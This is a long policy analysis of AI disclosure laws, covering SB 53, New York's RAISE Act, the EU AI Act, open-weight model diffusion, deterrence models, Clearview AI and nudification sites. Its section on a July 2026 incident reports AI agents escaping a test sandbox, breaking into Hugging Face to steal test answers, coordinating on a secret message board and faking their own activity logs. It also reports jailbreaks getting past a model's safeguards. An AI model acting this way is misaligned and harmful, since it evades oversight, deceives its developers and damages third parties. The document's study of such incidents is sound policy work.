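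Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. Illness fell just as much in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The study does not show whether kitchens became cleaner, but it removes the best evidence that the cards kept people out of hospital.

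Grades can also lose their meaning. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade didn't help diners choose between them, and in New York City a restaurant's good score barely predicted its next one. Ho found no visible fall in illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), using later data, found that salmonella infections in the city then fell about 5% a year faster than in the rest of the state. Grades may therefore help somewhat in some cities, but the 20% figure should no longer be used.

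American factories have reported their chemical releases to the Toxics Release Inventory since 1987. Reported releases of the chemicals listed from the start fell by almost half in the first decade. Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

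It is harder to say how much of the drop was real. Factories often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that some of the large reported declines did not match readings from government air monitors. The reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. A factory that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 must report the 4,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, just under the usual threshold, it reports nothing, even though it may still release 3,800. Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Tighter air pollution laws in the same years probably explain some of the rest.

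Even with these caveats, the inventory probably reduced pollution, because reporting tricks alone can't easily explain the link between share prices and later cuts. It is still the better precedent for AI disclosure, since both rely on what companies report about themselves.

### Where disclosure worked

These laws differ most clearly in whether an outsider can recognise a missing disclosure. Anyone can see that a restaurant without a card in the window is breaking the rule. A factory can stay below a threshold set in pounds, but the threshold isn't open to interpretation. Under Local Law 144, very few employers published anything, and an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or in violation. New York could fix this by making every large employer that uses hiring software file a short statement saying whether the law applies to it and why. Article 49(2)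 would have required much the same of AI providers in Europe, but legislators removed the requirement to give reasons.

Independent checking helps, but apparently less than one might expect. Inspectors assigned the restaurant grades, and the evidence that the grades had an effect is mixed, whereas the toxics inventory had weak checks and still seems to have changed what companies did. The case for checking is stronger for AI than these two examples suggest. A chemical release leaves some trace in the air, so an inflated claim can be caught later, but an employer's false account of how much weight it gave a score can be checked only against the employer's own records.

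Whether disclosure changes conduct depends mostly on who reads the information and what they can do about it. Investors could sell shares, and San Diego's council could cancel a contract. New York's council could not reject a police technology under the POST Act, and it responded to bad policies by requiring better ones. Job applicants can do almost nothing with an impact ratio. An annual vote also gives opponents a date to organise around, which may be why San Diego's council acted within days of the scandal.

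A council with the power to cancel may still not use it. San Diego's council had the same information-gathering process and the same right to cancel while it kept approving the cameras. It changed course when reporters found misuse and the politics of immigration changed, so a disclosure law that requires a vote probably mainly makes a government respond faster once people are already angry.

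## Disclosure duties on developers of the most capable models

Unlike the tools covered by hiring laws and surveillance ordinances, the most capable AI models have no single purpose. The same model can draft a letter, help a chemist and look for flaws in software, and the person asking about the flaws may be the software's owner or an attacker. Legislators had no single use to ban, and the obvious candidates, such as hacking, were already crimes. California, New York, Illinois and the EU therefore mostly require developers to describe their models' risks and report when something goes wrong.

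Legislators also knew too little to write detailed limits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, calls this an "evidence dilemma", essentially the Collingridge dilemma. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so California lets them choose their safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices.

### Three laws side by side

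Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked executive order. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has used the same compute and revenue thresholds since it was amended in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a similar one in Illinois, SB 315.

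The EU's AI Act imposes disclosure duties on every provider that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
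| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | A summary of training content |
| Must report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
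| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Under the European rules, more of the information also goes to the regulator. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. Under the code, they also have two to fifteen days to file a first incident report, depending on the harm.

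None of the three laws specifies how safe a model must be before release. SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it must follow any framework it publishes. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of breaking SB 53 by departing from its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). A company could avoid such accusations by following its framework more carefully or by writing a vaguer one.

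Congress could override the state laws but had not done so by the autumn of 2026. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed a proposal to do so through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left it out. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

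A legal challenge by the AI company xAI to another Californian law, AB 2013, could do more damage. xAI argued that the law, which requires training-data summaries, unlawfully compels it to speak. If a court applied the strictest free-speech test and struck the law down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

### How the July break-in became public

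In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

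On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems, KQED reported. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intruder was its own agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If that is right, even a strict reporting duty could not have brought the news sooner, because OpenAI did not know about the attack until then.

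SB 53 apparently contributed nothing. On 10 August a deputy director of California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. They point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as any of four things:

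- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last of these could apply, and only if all its conditions were met. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents had arguably used deception, and that the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack. But they doubted that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to prove but doesn't establish whether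 the risk was materially higher.

Under this definition, a developer that loses control of its models doesn't have to tell the state unless someone is injured. Even then, the report needs little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary account came sooner and gave more detail than the law would have required. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report, before harm occurs, any unexpected event that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, and would let officials demand the details.

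Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let the two groups investigate, and they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the two groups also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another case, the hijacking of a German website in May, and Anthropic and Meta announced incidents of their own.

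California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those numbers are right, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents. The subpoena produced the total but little detail. The state alleges that OpenAI handed over public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

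OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out over a difficulty every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### A lawsuit under older laws

The title page of the complaint Bonta filed on 16 November cited the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful business practice, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. But the complaint's central accusations are that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled people about its precautions, and neither depends on a disclosure statute. It would also be harder for the state to argue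 that OpenAI should have reported the July attack under SB 53, because the state's own emergency office had said the attack wasn't reportable.

The older law carries smaller fines. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and is seeking court orders that would require it to change them. Those orders probably matter more than the fines.

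Disclosure still matters in the case because the California Attorney General compares OpenAI's public promises of robust monitoring and secure sandboxes with what happened. A published safety framework could serve the same purpose in a future case. However, companies also learn from such lawsuits that it is safer to promise less.

### Brussels asks for details

The European Commission has stronger powers than California's emergency office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

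According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are better than the ones on SB 53's form, and the Commission could ask them without first proving that anyone had been injured.

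The public may never see the replies. A company could also give a falsely low number in answer to the first question, and the Commission would need its own evidence to notice. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Checking what developers report

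An open letter to the European Council in November 2026 addressed that weakness. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, which had both helped launch the call for international red lines. They objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

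California has the same problem. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". SB 53 does protect whistleblowers. That protection could matter more than the forms companies file, since an employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report.

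Some companies have begun to allow outside assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

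This improves on self-declaration because someone inside a company can compare a report with the records behind it. The company's power to set the scope is probably a bigger drawback than its power to redact, since readers can usually see that a passage is missing, and a narrow redaction leaves the conclusions intact. In the July investigation, METR and Redwood could publish what they found, but they had agreed not to look at the questions that would have embarrassed OpenAI most. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company can choose its evaluators and decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report, which a legal right of access would prevent.

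### Models below the line or behind closed doors

A compute threshold is easy to apply only if the amount of computing tracks what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how loose the connection is. A common estimate of training computing multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) active at each step and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

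6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained its model with about a thirtieth of the computing power that SB 53 sets as its threshold, and a third of the EU's, yet the model competed with the best American models of its time. DeepSeek wanted to save money, as every developer does, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid either law.

Developers can also evade compute thresholds deliberately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes ways to improve a model with little extra training, such as building on an existing model or giving the finished one more computing time for each answer. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting later fine-tuning towards the total. The EU goes further by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. In both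 places, usually only the developer knows how much computing it used, so the open letter calls for the EU to verify the amount.

SB 53's revenue threshold creates another gap. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework. It would only have to provide a shorter report on each model it released and report critical incidents.

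Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to cover, although they may be the most dangerous. One of the models involved in the July attack was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to keep using their best models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, and want disclosure to shift towards these models. SB 53 begins to do this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to the text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a developer that assesses risk superficially has little to summarise, so the duty works only if there are also minimum standards for the assessments.

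The EU's duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model in a sandbox might fit that description, but it no longer would if it broke into someone else's servers.

### A first step or a substitute

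Supporters of these laws see disclosure as preparation for binding limits. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says California is starting with transparency to build the evidence that future regulation needs. *Trust but Verify* says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month after the break-in, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

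Critics reply that disclosure replaced limits that legislators had already written. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it after eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". SB 53 left out both requirements, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped that ban.

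Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Both are guesses, and auditors might have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers didn't know about. It's also unfair to blame SB 53 for displacing SB 1047, because the governor had already vetoed that bill, and in 2025 the likely alternative to disclosure was no law at all. But a weak law can make a stronger one seem unnecessary. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 as its answer to frontier AI.

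The events of 2026 support the critics on one point. The break-in strengthened the case for stricter rules, but hardly any of the evidence came from the reporting system that was supposed to supply it. Most came from the victim, the company, invited investigators and a subpoena. SB 53 also has no mechanism for restricting developers based on the information it collects. The emergency services office sends a summary of incidents to the governor and legislature, who would have to pass a new law to stop anything. In Europe, the Commission can already question a developer, then evaluate its model, then ban the model's sale, though it has yet to show that it will.

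## What happens to each kind of rule as a capability spreads

The frontier laws are workable partly because there are few frontier developers. The European Commission, for example, knew whom to question about incidents. But within months of a leading model's release, someone usually publishes a model with most of the same abilities that anyone can download. A rule on how people use the capability then has to reach far more people.

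### How fast capabilities spread now

Researchers usually measure how fast capabilities spread by comparing closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only publicly available models, so open-weight models may be further behind the ones laboratories have in-house.

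Other measurements give longer gaps. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a four-month gap using a different general index and averaging over the first months of 2026. For hacking skills, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may better reflect the lag in practical work.

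It hardly matters to legislators which estimate is right. The EU's nudification ban was quick by legislative standards, and it still took almost nine months from the proposals of March 2026 to the day it applied.

Restricting a model can give defenders some time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, people could download a model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. That paper was published for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the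 research group's findings, also lists evidence that GLM-5.3 can be used for attacks. The model turned security fixes that Firefox had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so the UK institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But many lawful users want copies that don't depend on the supplier.

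The largest open-weight models still need more computing power than most people have at home, which gives enforcers a little more time. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

Programmers have been able to download free face-matching software for years, but they mostly lack a large collection of identified faces to search. A rule on face search can therefore still target the few companies that hold such collections.

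### A simple model of deterrence

A ban deters an operator if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from breaking the ban. As an invented example, suppose a regulator can make 1,000 inspections a year, spreads them evenly over a known list of operators, and fines every violator it visits €1 million.

| Operators | Inspections per operator, per year | Expected penalty for a violator |
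|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | At least €1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | €1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1 (a 10% chance) | €100,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 (a 2% chance) | €20,000 |

Under the same ban, an operator who gains €50,000 a year from the forbidden use would stop if there were 10,000 operators but carry on if there were 50,000. The threshold, here 20,000 operators, is the number of inspections times the fine, divided by the gain.

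Raising fines has limited effect on small operators, because they can't pay more than they own and EU law sets an even lower cap. Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the maximum fine under the AI Act for small and medium-sized companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. A one-person website with €200,000 in revenue therefore risks at most €14,000, even if the regulator is certain to catch it. If the site's profit margin is well above 7%, one such fine a year won't make it unprofitable, so the regulator would have to get it shut down.

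The model leaves out people who obey a law simply because it is the law, as most established companies probably do. It also assumes that inspectors know who the operators are and recognise every violation, which makes enforcement look easier than it is.

### The same sum for a duty to register

An operator usually gains much less by ignoring a duty to register than by ignoring a ban. If filing costs €5,000 in staff time, an expected penalty of €20,000 is enough to make operators file. With the same fines and inspections, the duty would keep deterring violators until there were 200,000 operators. On these numbers, registration holds up far better than a ban as a capability spreads, though legislators rarely set million-euro fines for failing to register.

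The advantage depends on the regulator already having a list of operators, but the register is often meant to provide that list. Suppose 500,000 companies might be using a kind of software, 50,000 of them are and must register, and half of those do. The other 25,000 are hidden among 475,000 companies that have filed nothing, most of which didn't have to. A random inspection of these companies now finds a violator about one time in 19. Each violator's chance of a visit drops to 0.2% and the expected penalty to about €2,100. That is less than the cost of filing, so even some of the companies that registered may doubt it was worthwhile.

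Someone who secretly breaks a ban can be as hard to find as someone who secretly fails to register a tool. But an inspector who finds a plainly forbidden use has found an offence, while one who finds an unregistered hiring tool still has to show that the duty to register covered it. New York's experience suggests that an employer could dispute this for a long time.

### Rules for the companies that operators depend on

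Enforcement is easier if the rule also applies to suppliers. If the 50,000 operators all rent servers from 20 hosting companies, the same 1,000 inspections could cover each host fifty times a year. A host earns perhaps a few hundred euros from each of these customers, so a modest penalty would persuade it to drop them. App stores, payment firms and search engines are in much the same position.

A company that earns little from a doubtful customer but risks a large fine will drop the customer without investigating, so lawful users such as artists and sex educators could lose their accounts along with the offenders. Some offenders will also move to hosts abroad or run the software at home, where they don't depend on a company that could cut them off.

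How much of this leakage a government can tolerate depends on how much harm a single violation does. Suppose supplier rules stop 95% of the 50,000 operators and leave 2,500. If each operator causes €10,000 of harm a year, the total falls from €500 million to €25 million, which would be a great success. Suppose instead that each operator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. With 50,000 operators, at least one catastrophe is practically certain, and with 2,500 the chance is still 92%. The government would have to cut the number of operators to 25 to bring that chance down to about 2.5%.

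A ban that some people evade can therefore be well worth having against fake nudes but nearly useless against engineered pathogens. For pathogens, governments probably do better to control the physical ingredients, as the chemical weapons treaty does with precursors.

### Fining a face search company abroad

Clearview AI is an example of a service that is easy to identify but hard to punish. The American company, which sells mainly to police, had collected more than 60 billion images by October 2025, up from three billion in 2020. By then regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands had fined it nearly €100 million for breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

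The company has hardly paid any of it. Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* reports that the company refuses to comply or pay "except in limited cases" and uses its lack of a European base to protect itself. In the model's terms, the chance of paying was close to zero even though the chance of getting caught was 100%.

The UK fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022, and the case was still in court in October 2026. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling two years later (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). According to its opponents, Clearview now argues that its work for foreign governments falls outside British data protection law. Privacy International, a charity that has joined the case on the regulator's side,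 replies that only governments can claim that kind of exemption.

Clearview argues that having to delete data, as the order that came with its fine requires, could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, a deletion order that a court could enforce would deter the company far more than any of the fines.

Other companies have also been slow to pay their fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish data protection regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, mostly on large technology companies, and that companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent. The comparison with Clearview is a little unfair, because Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. Companies with offices in Dublin will probably have to pay much of the money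 eventually, while Clearview may never have to.

Regulators have had more success keeping Clearview out of Europe than stopping it from collecting European faces. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police in 2021 for using the service. The Dutch regulator banned its use in the Netherlands and threatened to fine companies that work with it, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). Clearview said that year that it had no customers in the EU. Police forces and companies can't ignore regulators in their own country, so rules for users probably did more to keep Clearview out than fines on the provider.

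But European photographs stay in the database, and foreign agencies can search them. American immigration authorities are among the customers, as Techdirt noted in July 2026. The AI Act's ban on building face databases by scraping may not help, because the Act mostly covers systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there.

Vlačihová judges in *60 miliard tváří* that Europe's attempt to enforce its law against Clearview is going badly. PimEyes is even harder to contain because it sells to the public. Anyone can upload a photograph and see where else the face appears online, and The New York Times found in 2022 that a subscription cost about $30 a month. The company began in Poland and later moved its base outside the EU. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority in Germany opened proceedings against it in December 2022, but the site was still running more than two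 years later. A regulator can tell a police force to stop using Clearview, but PimEyes' customers include stalkers, worried parents and people looking for stolen pictures of themselves, none of whom appear on any list.

In October 2025 the privacy group noyb tried to raise the stakes by filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could in theory go to prison, a penalty the company can't take on for them. The threat still won't worry the managers much while they stay in the United States, though it might make them reconsider travelling to Austria.

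### Nudification tools

Regulators of nudification tools face many small operators selling something that is already cheap to copy. In July 2025 the online publication Indicator examined 85 such websites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated that 18 of them had taken in between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. At the top of that range, those sites would average about $2 million each a year in revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine for a small company of that size would be around $140,000, which a site with healthy profits could treat as a business expense.

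The same study found a much smaller group of suppliers. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of the 85 sites, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, also found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress people in photographs. By its count the apps had brought in $117 million, but that overstates the market for fake nudes because many of the apps also do ordinary face swaps and photo edits. Google and Apple removed or suspended many of them after the watchdog contacted the companies.

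Lawsuits against individual sites have had some success. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular ones in August 2024, and by the following June ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. But many others remained when Indicator counted its 85 sites a month later. In Australia, the company behind three widely used services withdrew them from the country in November 2025 after a warning from the online safety regulator. Australians can probably still reach them by disguising their location, but that extra step will deter some teenagers acting on impulse.

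Cutting off a supplier can work faster. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, shut down permanently in May 2025 after a service provider stopped serving it. Its users could go elsewhere, but they lost the archive and the forum where they exchanged techniques.

The largest known burst of this material came from a mainstream product. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edit it to show her in a bikini or less. Extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of "sexualised" included adults in swimwear, and it did not establish how many images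 showed real people who hadn't consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

Undressing apps had existed for years, but someone who had to find a dubious website and pay it might not have bothered, whereas X users already had a button for it. This suggests that how easily people can use a tool matters at least as much as whether the tool exists.

Pressure on just one company also changed what millions of users could do. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still got sexualised pictures from it in early February, even after telling it that the people shown did not consent. But Grok was probably producing far fewer of these pictures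 than in the first days of the year.

It is too early to measure the effect of the EU's ban, though most of the popular sites were still online a day after it began. In early 2026, Britain made it a crime to create such images of adults. That law applies to individual users, who are even more numerous than the sites, so if the deterrence model holds, few of them will expect to be caught.

### Should governments give up on controlling access?

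In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They conclude that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "must become central" to managing the risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argued that restricting a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so governments should work on reducing the damage it does once it has spread.

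Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no such bottleneck, and that controls on access delay its spread by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps limit what researchers could publish. Even then, one discovery that made training cheaper could undo these controls, and a country that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

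They would rather put the effort into making attacks fail. Schools, hospitals and power grids could get help to find and fix their own weaknesses, and companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests. Their best precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders, because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

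Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, and that the US government is not good at the patient, many-sided work of building resilience. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could take major websites offline. A delay of a few months can also be valuable, as Anthropic's gave defenders enough time to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and the Firefox result shows how cheaply attackers can exploit flaws in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so the disagreement is partly about where to spend additional money.

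Their argument is strong against attempts to ban a capability or restrict access to it, but much weaker against bans on particular uses. They object most to rules that restrict people in anticipation of harm, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A law against using AI to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph does none of these things. The EU's requirement that image generators have safeguards does burden toolmakers, but legislators passed it through the normal process, after the harm had happened.

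Kapoor and Narayanan also leave room for disclosure, counting transparency and auditing requirements among the measures that both sides of the debate support. In the months before a capability spreads, reports from the first laboratory to reach it could help hospitals and software makers decide which defences to work on.

The strongest objection to relying on resilience alone is that it does too little to protect particular people from harm. A schoolgirl has no way to stop a classmate from putting her face on a naked body, as a hospital can patch its software to stop an attack. The closest she can get to resilience is having the image removed quickly. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the whole school may have seen them by then.

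A ban gives a victim a claim against the offender if the law lets victims sue or a prosecutor takes the case. Even a law that most offenders escape can help the people who use it. For example, the Greek fine on Clearview followed a complaint on behalf of one woman who had asked to see her data, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*. In Illinois, a law against collecting people's face data without consent let the ACLU sue the company. In their 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States, which is more than all the European fines achieved.

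The Illinois case worked because Clearview is an American company with American customers, so it couldn't ignore an American court. A victim of an anonymous nudification site has no such leverage over the site. But the person who used it on her is often a classmate or former partner, and a local court can act against him without finding out who owns the server.

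## Rules that combine prohibition, permission and registration

The EU's rule on live facial recognition forbids its use except under certain conditions and requires the police to register their use of it. Detroit and Maryland have milder combinations of such rules, and Britain is planning one. If these combinations work, lawmakers don't always have to choose between banning a use of AI and requiring its disclosure.

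### What each strategy lacks alone

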